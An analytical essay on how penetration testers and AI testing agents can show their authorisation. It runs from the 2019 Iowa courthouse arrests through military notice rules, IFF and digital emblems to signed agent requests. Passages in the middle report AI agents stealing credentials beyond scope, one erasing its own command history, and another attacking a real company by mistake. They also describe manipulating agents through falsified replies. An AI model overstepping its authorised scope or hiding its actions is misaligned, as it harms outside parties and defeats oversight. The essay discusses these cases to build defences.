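In September 2019, sheriff's deputies in Iowa arrested two penetration testers who had shown them a genuine authorisation letter. The fullest account is *Plaintiffs' Statement of Facts in Resistance to Motion for Summary Judgment* (DeMercurio and Wynn, 2026), which the testers' side filed in a later lawsuit. It favours the testers, but much of it is based on the deputies' body-camera video.

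Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn worked for Coalfire, a security company that Iowa's Judicial Branch, the state court system, had hired to test its computers and buildings. The rules of engagement named the two men, listed the Dallas County Courthouse among the possible sites and allowed lockpicking. The client did not want anyone to warn local police. According to *De Mercurio and Wynn's Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County* (2026), a state trooper came across the pair at another building that week, verified their authorization and let them continue. Their contact found their business card on his desk and emailed his congratulations.

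Late on the night of 10 September, the testers found a door of the Dallas County Courthouse unlocked. They closed it, let it lock, and opened it again by slipping a plastic cutting board through the crack, as KrebsOnSecurity recounts. They set off the alarm and stayed for the police. The first officer arrived at about 12.31 a.m. Ten minutes later the testers came down the stairs with their hands up and handed over their driving licences and the letter. A sergeant phoned Andrew Shirley, a court official who had signed the letter, and Shirley told him it covered the situation. By 12.54 a deputy had told the testers they could go.

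They stayed to swap stories, and one officer asked how to get a job like that. Then Sheriff Chad Leonard arrived, uninvited, and told the testers that the courthouse belonged to the county, not the court. In less than 45 seconds he told an officer to take them into custody, and deputies arrested them for burglary at 1.04 a.m.

They spent about 20 hours in jail. At a hearing that morning, a magistrate raised their bail from $5,000 to $50,000 each. She later said that nobody had told her who had hired them, and that she would have considered releasing them without bail if she had known.

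Leonard later testified that he had not believed Shirley, because Shirley would not come to the jail. Shirley denies being asked to. By Leonard's account, a call the next morning from a court administrator he already knew and trusted convinced him. The testers regard this as an excuse made up afterwards, since on the video he never questions who they are or who sent them. If the doubt was real, it shows that a known voice is much more convincing than a number printed on the letter. Even a call from someone he knew would not have got them out of jail that night, because his stated objection was that the state had no right to let them in.

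That objection was self-interested but had some merit. The state court administration initially made things worse by announcing that it had hired Coalfire to test electronic access to records, not for "forced entry into a building" (Associated Press, 2019). An outside law firm hired to investigate for the courts found ambiguous contracts and poor supervision, but no deception or ill intent by Coalfire or the court administrators (Associated Press, October 2019). The state seemed to have authority over security in the parts of a courthouse that it oversees, but it was unclear whether that authority extended beyond the courtrooms, jury rooms and judges' chambers.

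The testers' lawyers had a decent reply. The county has to give the courts space in the building, a judge chaired its security committee, and in 2017 the Iowa Supreme Court had banned weapons in the public areas of courthouses across the state. But the power to set security rules doesn't obviously include the power to let outsiders enter at midnight, and no court has decided the question.

The wording of the rules gave both sides something to work with.

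| Subject | What the rules provided | How the two sides took it |
|---|---|---|
| Hours | 6 a.m. to 6 p.m. Mountain time in one section; "day and evening" for physical tests in another | Leonard cited the first. The testers cited the second, which they read as running until 6 a.m. |
| Doors | Lockpicking allowed, forcing doors open forbidden | Leonard counted slipping the latch with a tool as forcing. The testers counted it as permitted, and they had damaged nothing |
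| Alarms | No attempts to subvert them | Leonard said they had tried to turn the alarm off. Coalfire denied it, and he could not point to evidence when questioned under oath |
| Place | The courthouse, by name | Leonard said that the state could not offer it. The testers had gone to the address they were given |

Iowa is not in the Mountain time zone. The contacts on the letter also did not all agree. KrebsOnSecurity quotes an Ars Technica report that one did not answer and another did not believe the men had permission for physical intrusions.

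Coalfire's chief executive, Tom McAndrew, told KrebsOnSecurity that the company hadn't known that the state owned some things and the county others. The ownership check in PTES is meant to prevent this sort of mistake, though ownership is easier to check for an internet address than for a building with two sets of occupants. McAndrew said Coalfire would probably insist in future that clients tell law enforcement before a test of a public body. Chris Nickerson, who runs another testing firm, blamed poor planning and contract management for putting testers in danger.

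Prosecutors reduced the charges to trespass and dropped them on 30 January 2020. The men sued the county and Leonard, and on 21 January 2026 they settled for $600,000, according to their lawyer in Diaz (2026), *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard*. Diaz called the affair a "turf war" between the sheriff and the courts. The county did not admit liability, and because the case never reached trial, it left no ruling to guide future cases, as Breached.Company's *A Chilling Precedent for Cybersecurity Professionals* points out. Reason's *Brickbat* (2026) notes that Leonard still insisted the testers had acted illegally. The current county attorney, Matt Schultz, has said he would prosecute if it happened again, The Cyber Express reports.

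In October 2019 the Iowa Supreme Court responded by prohibiting testers from physically breaking in or entering after hours, and it told administrators to consult sheriffs on contracts.

Within half an hour of the first officer's arrival, the deputies had established who the men were and who had sent them, and nobody at the scene seems to have thought they meant harm. The argument was about whether the person who signed their letter had the authority to give them permission. A cryptographic signature on the letter would have made no difference, because nobody disputed who had signed it.

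### Research that nobody commissioned

Many people look for security flaws without a contract, so they have no letter to show. The nearest substitute is a vulnerability disclosure policy, in which an organisation tells the public which of its systems they may examine, by what methods, and where to report flaws. In 2020 the US cybersecurity agency CISA ordered federal civilian agencies to publish such policies. Each agency had to commit in its policy not to recommend or pursue legal action over research that it judged to be a good-faith attempt to follow the policy.

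Lawyers call that kind of promise a safe harbour. HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties (schemes that pay researchers for reporting flaws), offers its clients standard wording for one. The client agrees to treat good-faith research as authorised and waives any terms of service that would forbid it. The wording also warns researchers that the promise doesn't bind third parties, which was the problem in Iowa. An organisation can waive only its own right to complain, so its cloud provider could still object and a prosecutor could still bring charges.

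Since May 2022, the US Justice Department's charging policy has directed federal prosecutors to decline a case under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, if the evidence shows that the defendant was doing, and meant to do, good-faith security research. The researcher's sole purpose in accessing the computer must have been to test, investigate or fix a flaw. They must have worked in a way designed to avoid harm, and they must use the results mainly to make such systems safer. Finding a flaw in order to extort its owner doesn't count, even if the person calls it research.

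Intent does matter here, and the policy sensibly judges it by how carefully someone worked and what they did with the result. But prosecutors make that judgment afterwards, with time to collect evidence, so the policy is not much help to a defender who has to decide quickly during a suspected attack. It also doesn't restrict state prosecutors or private lawsuits, so it would not have protected the men in Iowa from a county charge of burglary.

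Portugal went further in December 2025 and put an exemption into its cybercrime law. Researchers escape punishment if they are looking only for flaws they did not create, seek no profit beyond their normal pay, and report promptly to the system's owner and the national cybersecurity centre. They must do only what is needed to find the flaw. The law rules out phishing, stealing passwords, installing malware and disrupting services, and it requires researchers to delete any data they obtained within ten days of the flaw being fixed. In the same month, Britain's security minister said the government was looking at a statutory defence for researchers.

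An AI agent's operator could in principle rely on such rules, but several of the agents in the 2026 incidents would have failed the Portuguese test because they took credentials and used them to gain further access. A claim to be doing research, like hackerbot-claw's, gives no protection under any of these rules unless the agent's conduct matches it.

### Labels on the traffic

Researchers who scan large parts of the internet can't contact every owner first. The technical document RFC 9511 (*Attribution of Internet Probes*, 2023) describes two ways they can identify themselves. They can publish a text file, probing.txt, at a fixed location on the address the probes come from or on its registered domain name. The file contains a contact, an expiry date and a description of the project. Or they can put a link to that file in the probe itself.

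The two methods fail in different ways. Anybody can copy a link into a packet, including someone who wants a university to get the blame. A file on the source address is better evidence, because whoever put it there has to control something at that address. But the file doesn't work well when many machines share one public address. A link in the packet still works in that case, although some networks may drop packets with unexpected contents. Under the RFC, a recipient who can't confirm the information should treat the probe as though it had no label.

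The file can also name the wrong party. When agents attacked Hugging Face from a Modal customer's machine, a file on that machine would have named the customer, if it named anyone.

Many bug bounty programmes use a simpler label. They ask researchers to add a header to each web request, such as "X-Bug-Bounty" followed by their username on the platform. The company can then pick out the researcher's traffic in its logs and contact them through the platform if something breaks. But an intruder can copy the header, and it labels only web requests, not commands a researcher types after gaining command-line access to a server.

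A tester who reaches someone else's system by mistake needs to find its owner. The standard way is to check security.txt, a text file at a fixed place on a website, defined in RFC 9116 in 2022. It gives a contact, an expiry date and, optionally, a link to the disclosure policy. The RFC warns researchers not to take the file's presence as permission to test. An agent could read the file in a fraction of a second and send a message that it had arrived by mistake, but the contact might not read the message in time.

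### How AI testing agents keep to their scope

An AI testing agent usually gets its rules of engagement as text in its prompt. In *ATOBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), five models attacked copies of a deliberately insecure practice website. The system prompt stated the agent's role as an authorized tester, the target scope, what it had to verify and how to report. Other limits did not depend on the agent reading anything. Each run had its own isolated copy of the website, the only target address given to the agent was that of a proxy in front of the copy, and the run ended after 40 or 70 tool calls, depending on the task.

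The proxy passed on the agents' requests unchanged but falsified some of the replies. In one of the three tasks, it made another user's shopping basket look like the agent's own. In another, it hid the evidence that an attack on the database had worked. In that task, the agents took a median of 14 extra actions and repeated themselves more, and none of the five models recovered a properly supported finding. Chen and colleagues were studying how agents check for vulnerabilities, and did not test whether they respect scope. But an agent that relies on a system's replies to work out who owns that system can make the same kind of mistake, even when nobody is deceiving it. It is better for a person to check ownership before the agent starts.

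Ordinary testing software already has firmer barriers. Burp Suite, a popular tool for testing websites, can drop every request to an address outside the scope its user has entered. A firewall or proxy can block an AI agent's out-of-scope requests in the same way, wherever the agent believes it is. The 2026 evaluations had no such barrier, and some also lacked a clear statement of scope.

AI penetration testing agents vary widely in how much of their work a person sees. *Toward Secure AI-Powered Penetration Testing Agents* (T Y and Nath, 2026) surveys about twenty of them. In PentestGPT, a person checks each command before it runs. HackSynth runs without human involvement, and ReaperAI was built to need as little human help as possible. T Y and Nath argue that most safeguards for language models were made for chat, where a person is watching and the output is only text. A testing agent reads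 material that its target controls and turns its own output straight into commands, so someone who manipulates it could make it attack the wrong system. Their comparison includes columns for planning, memory, tool use and human oversight, but none for how an agent stays within its permitted targets.

The human arrangements also depend on everybody having time to talk. In Iowa, the testers waited on the steps for about twelve minutes between producing their letter and being free to go, which is quick for a check made by phone after midnight. The agents at Hugging Face averaged more than two actions a minute over several days. At that rate, an agent would take about 30 more actions during a twelve-minute call, and over 5,000 in the roughly 36 hours that OpenAI's email about Medicare went unread. So an agent should stop when someone challenges it, and the contact needs a switch to stop it from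 outside if it doesn't.

Deconfliction could get faster with AI agents, because software can record every command an agent runs and could check a defender's query against that record in seconds, without waiting for a person to respond. The record has to be kept where the agent can't change it, because an agent may clean up its own history, as one of AISI's agents did.

Rules written in prose are harder for an agent to follow because they can be read in more than one way. Two sets of people read Iowa's rules and disagreed about whether midnight was in the evening and whether opening a door with a cutting board counted as forcing it. An agent would have to choose between readings thousands of times, and under pressure to finish its task, it may well choose the convenient one. Operators can turn some terms into settings that a machine enforces, such as addresses, dates and a maximum rate of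 requests. They can't do this with "avoid significant damage" or with a company's name. Opus 4.7, for example, attacked a real business that had the same name as its fictional target. For terms like these, the operator can at least require the agent to stop and ask.

Many of the designs in T Y and Nath's survey also divide the work among agents. In AutoPentest and AutoPentester, a supervisor agent hands subtasks to specialised workers. Suppose the client has permitted an attack on the payroll server but forbidden any change to bank details, and the supervisor tells a worker only to "get into payroll and prove it". The worker has never seen the exclusion, so it might change a bank detail to prove that it got in. If a defender asks the worker who authorized it, it can only name the supervisor, which is another agent.

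Coalfire's testers had the full rules on a laptop in a backpack and offered to show them. Each worker agent needs the equivalent, so every subtask must include the exclusions, the engagement's reference number and the emergency contact. If all the workers must connect through a proxy, it can enforce the list of addresses even on those that never received it. The proxy can't easily recognise a forbidden change to bank details, so the account the workers use on the payroll server should not have permission to make one.

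## How do armed forces keep a manoeuvre from being taken for an attack?

Armies rehearse invasions close to other countries' borders, warships shadow foreign warships, and governments test missiles designed to carry nuclear weapons. The other side sees much of this but can't be sure what it is for. A guard who catches a penetration tester can phone the client, but rival governments have no common authority to vouch for them. Their armed forces have relied instead on notices, rules of behaviour, telephone lines, codes and emblems, some of which worked between enemies who assumed each other's intentions were hostile.

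### When defence looks like attack

Political scientists call the underlying problem the security dilemma. Jervis (1978) explained in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. Bars on a householder's windows don't threaten the neighbours, but a navy large enough to keep Britain's shipping lanes open could also raid other countries' coasts, whatever Britain intended.

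States that all want peace can still end up in conflict this way. Jervis borrows an example from Rousseau, in which a group of hunters will catch a stag if everyone stays in position. Each hunter would rather have the stag than a rabbit, but may chase a passing rabbit if he suspects that someone else is about to. Voicing that suspicion makes the problem worse, because the others then expect him to leave.

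How quickly a state reacts depends on what it would lose by wrongly trusting the other side. A state that can survive a surprise attack can wait and see, while a more vulnerable one may have to act on the first ambiguous sign. The same is true of a company that suspects a cyberattack. If it has good backups and can isolate a server, it has time to phone and check before it reacts.

*Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd, 2000) describes how a peaceful state might escape the dilemma by taking a step that would hurt it if its rival took advantage. This reassures a trustworthy rival if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take such risks for mutual cooperation.

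Suppose a state makes a concession, and its rival has a 20% chance of exploiting it and an 80% chance of cooperating. The state loses L if the rival exploits the concession and gains G if the rival cooperates. It gains on average if 0.8G is more than 0.2L, so it will risk any L below 4G. If cooperation is worth 10 to a peaceful state but only 2 to an aggressor, the peaceful state will risk up to 40 and the aggressor only up to 8. A concession that puts 20 at risk therefore identifies the state as peaceful. This stops working if an aggressor values its rival's trust just as highly, for instance because it plans to attack once the rival relaxes.

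*Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* applies this reasoning to Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader. In December 1988 he announced that he would cut 500,000 troops and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe, along with units trained to cross rivers under fire. An army planning to invade West Germany would have needed those units, and NATO could watch them leave. Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested Kydd's model in laboratory experiments and reported strong support for it, although the players risked far less than a government does.

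### Able Archer 83

In November 1983, NATO headquarters in Western Europe practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. The exercise, Able Archer 83, took place mainly in command posts, with few troops in the field. NATO held an Able Archer exercise every year, but the 1983 one used new message formats and simulated forces moving through every stage of alert.

The exercise came at a bad time. In September a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, and the United States was about to deploy new nuclear missiles in West Germany. Since 1981, Soviet intelligence officers abroad had been under orders to look for signs of a surprise nuclear attack. During the exercise, the Soviet air force put units in East Germany and Poland on higher alert and prepared some aircraft to carry nuclear weapons. Leonard Perroots, the US Air Force's intelligence chief in Europe, saw signs of unusual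 activity but advised against raising the American alert.

Historians disagree about how close this came to disaster. In a 1984 estimate, American intelligence analysts judged that Soviet leaders had not believed war was imminent. In 1990 the president's intelligence advisory board concluded that the United States might have put relations with Moscow on "a hair trigger". The government kept that review secret until 2015. Nate Jones, who campaigned for its release, also considers the danger serious. Simon Miles disagrees. His 2020 article "The War Scare That Wasn't" draws on archives from the Soviet side to argue that Moscow followed the exercise closely and knew it was not an attack.

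The air force's alert is well documented, but a cautious commander might order one without expecting an attack. There is much less evidence of what the top leaders believed, so the stronger claim, that Moscow nearly launched a nuclear strike, remains unproven. Perroots's advice was sensible either way, because a higher American alert would have looked like confirmation to anyone in Moscow who feared an attack. The advisory board thought the officers had acted correctly but on instinct, because nobody had told them how nervous Moscow might be.

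### Announcing an exercise or a missile test

The main European agreement on military exercises is the Vienna Document, which the members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe adopted in 1990 and last revised in 2011. It requires a state to give the others at least 42 days' notice of a large exercise on land, and to invite observers to the largest ones. Arms Control Association's *The Vienna Document* (2023) lists the thresholds, and an exercise has to reach only one of them for the requirement to apply.

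| Forces taking part | Notice required from | Observers required from |
|---|---|---|
| Troops | 9,000 | 13,000 |
| Battle tanks | 250 | 300 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 500 | 500 |
| Artillery pieces, mortars and rocket launchers | 250 | 250 |

Other states can check what they are told. Each year they also exchange details of their forces and equipment, and each must accept up to three inspections and between one and 15 visits to verify its data. A state worried by unusual military activity can ask for an explanation and then for a meeting.

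These rules would not have required NATO to announce Able Archer. The thresholds are based on numbers of soldiers and heavy weapons, but the alarming part of that exercise was the messages between headquarters. A state can also stay below the thresholds on purpose. Alexander Graef, in European Leadership Network's *Not so quiet on the Western Front* (2025), describes how Russia split large exercises into smaller ones under separate commands. Russia also held surprise readiness inspections, which are exempt from advance notice.

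Even an exercise that everyone knows about can become an attack, so holding one is no evidence of what the troops will do next. Graef notes that major exercises preceded Russia's interventions in Georgia in 2008 and in Ukraine in 2014 and 2022. Several states used the Vienna Document to ask about the Russian build-up near Ukraine in April and December 2021. In February 2022, Russian troops who had gone to Belarus for a real joint exercise invaded Ukraine from there, although they were supposed to return home when the exercise ended.

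The questions had some use, since a state that refuses to answer gives others a reason to prepare. Graef argues that these measures build confidence only if governments treat a breach as a sign of political intent and attach consequences to it, which they often failed to do. An unanswered query about an AI agent should likewise count against the agent.

Russia permanently abandoned the Vienna Document in March 2022. According to the German Federal Foreign Office's *The Vienna Document on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (2025), many other states still carry out the document's inspections and visits. Belarus gave notice of Zapad 2025, its exercise with Russia, and invited observers. Belarusian diplomats complained through the Russian news agency TASS that NATO and EU members had ignored the invitation, although American, Turkish and Hungarian officers attended. Graef warns that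 observers learn little from short briefings and staged scenes, and need to see full-scale combat activities.

Notice of missile launches has held up better. Under a 1988 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, Washington and Moscow still tell each other at least 24 hours before launching an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile. They give the planned date, the launch area and the expected impact area. Igor Korotchenko, a Russian military commentator, told TASS that these notices let early-warning crews assess a launch beforehand and simply track it, with less risk of mistaking it for a nuclear attack.

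The other side can compare the notice with what its satellites and radars observe. An attacker could announce a test as cover, but a notice for one missile heading towards an empty stretch of ocean wouldn't explain fifty missiles heading towards cities. Similarly, a defender who is told that an AI testing agent will scan certain addresses on Tuesday afternoon can check the agent's activity against those details, which is also how deconfliction works in a penetration test.

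The notice also has to reach the people watching the radar. In January 1995, Norway launched a scientific rocket to study the northern lights after informing Russia. The message did not get to the early-warning crews, who briefly took the rocket for a possible missile attack, and the alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin. OpenAI's email about Medicare went astray in much the same way.

The 1988 agreement still works in 2026, even though New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired on 5 February (Liang, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, 2026). In August the Russian foreign ministry said it exchanges launch notices with the United States on a reciprocal basis (RT, *В МИД России назвали несостоятельным призыв США уведомлять о пусках ракет*, 2026). A wider arrangement, the Hague Code of Conduct, has 145 participants (Finnish Ministry for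 Foreign Affairs, *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches*, 2026), but China isn't among them.

The Russian ministry was responding to a statement that the United States and forty other countries made after a Chinese test in July. China had fired a submarine-launched missile that came down about 300 km east of Tonga, according to Taiwanese sources cited in the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* (2026). China had told several countries beforehand and closed the area to ships and aircraft, but the 41 countries considered the warning inadequate. They asked for at least 24 hours' notice and details such as the general class of missile, Defence Connect's *A nod to China* reports. A vague notice an hour before launch may keep ships away, but it gives neighbouring governments little time to decide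 whether to believe it.

### Rules for ships that meet at sea

In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships deliberately bumped each other, and ships and aircraft on both sides made threatening moves. The two navies signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in May 1972. It requires ships to avoid collisions, stay out of the other side's formations, use recognised signals when manoeuvring nearby, and keep a safe distance when spying on another ship. The summary by the Federation of American Scientists also lists a ban on simulating attacks.

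When a crew aims its guns or missile launchers at a foreign ship as practice or as a taunt, the other crew has to guess whether it is about to fire. If both navies agree not to do this, anyone who still does it looks much more dangerous, and an honest captain loses very little by complying. Such a rule is simpler than an announcement because it removes the ambiguous act, so the other crew doesn't have to believe an explanation of it. Operators of AI testing agents could similarly agree never to take certain steps outside a contracted target, such as using stolen credentials. An agent that took one of those steps would lose the benefit of the doubt.

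Both crews can see and photograph a breach of the Incidents at Sea agreement, and the navies meet to review each other's complaints. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Revisit Incidents at Sea* explains that the negotiators settled for general rules of conduct rather than set distances for intercepts. They extended the agreement in 1973 to protect non-military ships.

The Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea applies similar rules to more navies. The 21 members of the Western Pacific Naval Symposium, including China, Japan and the United States, approved it in April 2014. *Avoiding Incidents at Sea* (Zhou, 2014) lists the code's advice to keep a safe distance and to avoid aerobatics and mock attacks near other ships. The code also advises crews not to point guns, missiles or fire-control radars at them. A fire-control radar guides a weapon to its target, so switching one on can look like the last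 step before firing.

The evidence for such a breach isn't always clear. In December 2018, Japan accused a South Korean destroyer of aiming its fire-control radar at a Japanese patrol aircraft. South Korea denied this and complained that the aircraft had flown threateningly low. In June 2024, the two governments agreed on how to prevent a repeat, but they still disagreed about what had happened.

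### Did the rules at sea reduce incidents?

John Lehman, the US Navy Secretary, said in 1985 that incidents with the Soviet navy were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s, according to Zhou. That fits the view of many naval officers that the 1972 agreement worked. But relations between the two governments also improved in the 1970s, and nobody can say how many incidents there would have been without the agreement. Lehman was also judging his own navy's policy. The strongest evidence for the agreement is that incidents stayed below their earlier level in the early 1980s, when relations were very bad again.

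The rules did not prevent every clash. In February 1988, Soviet ships bumped two American warships in the Black Sea. The Americans were asserting a right of passage, which Moscow disputed, through waters that the Soviet Union claimed. The Soviet crews understood this and hit the ships deliberately, to show that they had no right to be there. Rules meant to prevent misunderstanding don't help much in a dispute like this.

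The results in the western Pacific are less encouraging. The Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in the two years to autumn 2023, more than in the previous decade. This is one side's count, and it includes encounters that the 2014 code doesn't cover. The code is voluntary, and *Code for unplanned encounters at sea and its practical limitations* points out that it applies only to naval ships and aircraft, while most incidents in the East and South China Seas involve civilian law-enforcement vessels.

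The 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement (IncSea) remains formally in force, but there is less goodwill between the parties. American and Russian delegations celebrated its fortieth anniversary by drinking vodka together in Washington. Ten years later, with Russia at war in Ukraine, the Naval Historical Foundation's *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (2022) predicted that there would be no similar celebration.

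A later agreement deals with a problem closer to that of the AI agents that strayed onto outsiders' systems. The *Agreement on the Prevention of Dangerous Military Activities* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1990), which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in June 1989, covers, among other things, soldiers who enter the other country's territory by mistake, and provides radio signals for contacting them. The two governments accepted in advance that an intruder might be lost, and gave local commanders a way to find out before opening fire.

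### A line to the other command

Washington and Moscow set up their first direct link in 1963, after messages between them took hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis. It was in place during Able Archer, but there is no sign that anyone used it to ask about the exercise. Asking can reveal what a government knows from intelligence, and a frightened leader may not believe a reassuring answer.

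A hotline may also go unanswered when it is most needed. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin. Zhou, then at China's Academy of Military Science, had complained in 2014 that the hotline between the two militaries connected only the most senior officers and was used to react to crises rather than prevent them.

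Lines between local commands are faster. In 2015 the United States and Russia opened one between their headquarters for operations in Syria, to keep their aircraft apart. On 7 February 2018, several hundred fighters advanced on a post with American troops near the Syrian town of Khasham. American officers called the Russians, who said the fighters were not theirs. The Americans then attacked with aircraft and artillery and killed many of them, including Russian mercenaries from the Wagner group.

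The line was working, but the Russian command answered that the fighters were "not ours", perhaps because it did not control the mercenaries or preferred not to admit to them. That left the fighters without anyone to vouch for them. A company whose AI agents work through contractors or rented machines could give a similar answer in good faith, so the company's contact needs a current record of every agent the company might have to answer for.

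### Asking for a reply that an enemy can't produce

Before the Normandy landings in June 1944, the Allies painted black and white stripes on their aircraft so that their own gunners would not shoot them down. They kept the plan secret until just before the invasion, because the Germans could have painted the same stripes.

Identification friend or foe (IFF) uses a challenge and reply instead of a visible label. In modern military systems, the interrogator and the aircraft share a secret key, K. The interrogator sends a fresh challenge, r, and the aircraft returns a reply calculated from both, f(K, r). An enemy who records the exchange can't reuse the reply, because the next challenge will be different. The enemy might still relay the new challenge to a genuine friendly aircraft and pass back its reply, so the timing of the reply also matters.

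A correct reply to an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal is good evidence that an aircraft carries the right equipment and key. A missing reply is much weaker evidence that the aircraft is hostile, because it may be civilian, have the wrong codes loaded or have a broken transponder. In March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado as it returned to Kuwait from Iraq, killing both crew members. A British inquiry found that the Tornado's IFF had probably failed, and the battery had classified the aircraft as an anti-radar missile.

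IFF also does not reveal intent. A pilot with a valid key can fire on the wrong target, and a captured transponder may work until the side that lost it changes the key. IFF identifies members of a group, which is enough in air defence only because they seldom attack one another on purpose.

### Emblems that it is a crime to abuse

Medical units have used a red cross on a white background in war since 1864, and the red crescent and red crystal now have the same function. The law of war protects medical staff, patients and hospitals, and the emblem only makes their status visible. Anyone with red paint could easily copy it and claim the same status.

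The law punishes abuse of the emblem to help keep it believable. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy, which means leading the enemy to believe that the law requires them to protect someone, while intending to betray that trust. Pretending to surrender in order to open fire is perfidy. Camouflage, decoys and false radio messages are lawful ruses, because they don't exploit a promise of protection. The ban resembles the tied-hands signals that Fearon described, in that an honest ambulance driver never faces the penalty.

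Armies also have a selfish reason to comply, since soldiers who have seen one false ambulance may fire on the next real one. But the cheat benefits immediately and shares the damage with everyone else who relies on the emblem. In July 2008, Colombian soldiers disguised as aid workers freed 15 hostages from the FARC guerrillas, and one of the soldiers wore the Red Cross emblem. President Álvaro Uribe apologised to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), but future medical workers bore most of the risk.

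A label for authorized AI testing would need a similar rule, making it an offence to misuse the label even if the intruder steals nothing. Military training and law have supported the Red Cross emblem for more than 150 years, and some fighters still abuse it. A new label would lack that history, and its users would be much harder to identify than soldiers on a battlefield.

### Proposals for machines

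In March 2023, a Russian fighter struck the propeller of an American MQ-9 drone over the Black Sea, and the drone's human operators on the ground had to bring it down in the water. The American defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, spoke with the Russian defence minister by telephone the next day. With an autonomous aircraft, though, the other side might not be able to tell whether a sudden turn was an order, a programmed response or a fault.

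In a 2021 report for the Center for a New American Security, a research institute, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement" to deal with such encounters, modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. They also suggested that governments might keep autonomous systems out of areas where an unexpected reaction would be especially dangerous.

The 1972 rules depend on captains who recognise a dangerous situation and use their judgment. Software needs more exact instructions, such as how close a drone may come to another vessel, and the drone's owner would have to make sure that it followed them. An observer can check whether a drone kept its distance but not how it would react to a warning shot, so a government might have to reveal some of that behaviour in advance. Armed forces will be reluctant to do so, because an enemy who knows how a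 machine reacts can provoke or evade it. An exclusion zone is easier to accept and to verify, since a drone is either in the zone or outside it.

The ICRC has proposed a digital version of its emblem for the computer systems of hospitals and aid organisations. In a 2022 report, it considered putting the mark in files on a device, in a domain name or in an internet address. ADEM, a design from researchers at ETH Zurich, adds digital signatures so that governments and other authorities can endorse an organisation's right to use the emblem. An attacker can then check whether its own government recognises the mark. ADEM also lets attackers check without revealing themselves, because a military hacker who had to reveal an interest in a hospital's network would probably skip the check.

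In October 2024, states and Red Cross and Red Crescent societies encouraged the ICRC to continue this work. In 2025, the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, set up a working group to agree on a common way for software to find and verify digital emblems. A technical standard won't give the emblem legal force, so governments may also have to amend the existing treaty rules or adopt new ones.

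A digital emblem shows a visitor what a system is but gives no evidence of the visitor's intent. It could still help an honest AI agent that has strayed, much as a banner forbidding access stopped Opus 4.7 in most replays. Software can check for the emblem before every action, and a proxy could block connections to any system that carries it.

The main objection is that the emblem would also help attackers find hospitals. A criminal looking for a ransom may prefer a victim that can't safely go an hour without its computers, and software could search the whole internet for emblems. The ICRC acknowledged this danger in its report. Many hospitals are already easy to identify from their websites and network names, so the emblem would often reveal little. It would reveal more about an aid group's rented server with an anonymous address, which is especially dangerous where armed groups target aid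 workers. Such an organisation should be free to leave the emblem off, or to remove it quickly if the danger grows.

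## How can an agent prove who it is and whom it acts for?

Military identification friend or foe (IFF) works because the aircraft and the gunners already share a secret key. A company that notices an unknown AI agent shares no such key with it. Digital signatures remove the need for a shared secret by using a pair of matching keys. The agent's operator keeps one key private and publishes the other. Software combines the private key with a message to produce the signature, which is a long number. Anyone can use the public key to check that the signature fits the message, but can't use it to make new signatures. If someone alters a single character of the message, the check fails. A valid signature therefore shows that someone holding the private key signed this exact message, but not who that is, so somebody still has to connect the public key to a person or an organisation.

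### Following one signed request

Web Bot Auth, which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) is developing as a standard, has progressed further on the open web than any other scheme. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) sets out the current draft. Suppose Harbour, an invented security firm, sends an agent to a shop's website.

Harbour first creates a pair of keys and puts the public one in a file at a fixed address on its website. It doesn't have to register with the shop or any central body. When the agent requests a page, its software adds three lines to the request. One gives the address of Harbour's website. Another lists the parts of the request that the signature covers, the signature's start and expiry times, and a fingerprint of the key. The third contains the signature.

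The shop's server fetches Harbour's key file over an encrypted connection, picks the key with the matching fingerprint and uses it to check the signature. It can keep a copy of the file for later requests. Often a security company that filters the website's incoming traffic, such as Cloudflare, does this for the shop.

The server has to record where each key came from. Otherwise an attacker could publish a key on its own site, wait for the server to store it, and then sign a request with that key while giving OpenAI's address. A server that didn't check the key's origin would find the signature valid and log a visit from OpenAI. OpenAI couldn't detect the fraud, because the server wouldn't have fetched OpenAI's key file.

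If the check succeeds, the shop knows that someone with a key published at Harbour's address signed the request. Meunier and Major say the check does not establish who runs the agent, whether it is benign or whether it has permission.

The protocol doesn't link the signer to an accountable principal, so the shop has to make that link another way. It might already know Harbour, or find a phone number on its website. But an intruder can buy a domain cheaply, publish a key there and sign every request correctly. Hackerbot-claw, which called itself a research agent while stealing credentials, could have done this, though it would have needed one of OpenAI's private keys to sign as OpenAI. A signature is therefore an improvement on the user-agent string, the line of text in which a program gives its name, because anyone can copy that string.

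### Who signs and who checks

Rijo's *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (2026) reports that Cloudflare proposed the scheme in May 2025 and that an IETF working group adopted it on 1 September 2026. By then several large companies were already using it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting* explains how sites can recognise signed requests from ChatGPT's cloud browser. Akamai, Cloudflare, HUMAN and Vercel check these requests automatically. Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* warns that Google signs only some of its agents' requests, and advises sites to keep checking IP addresses.

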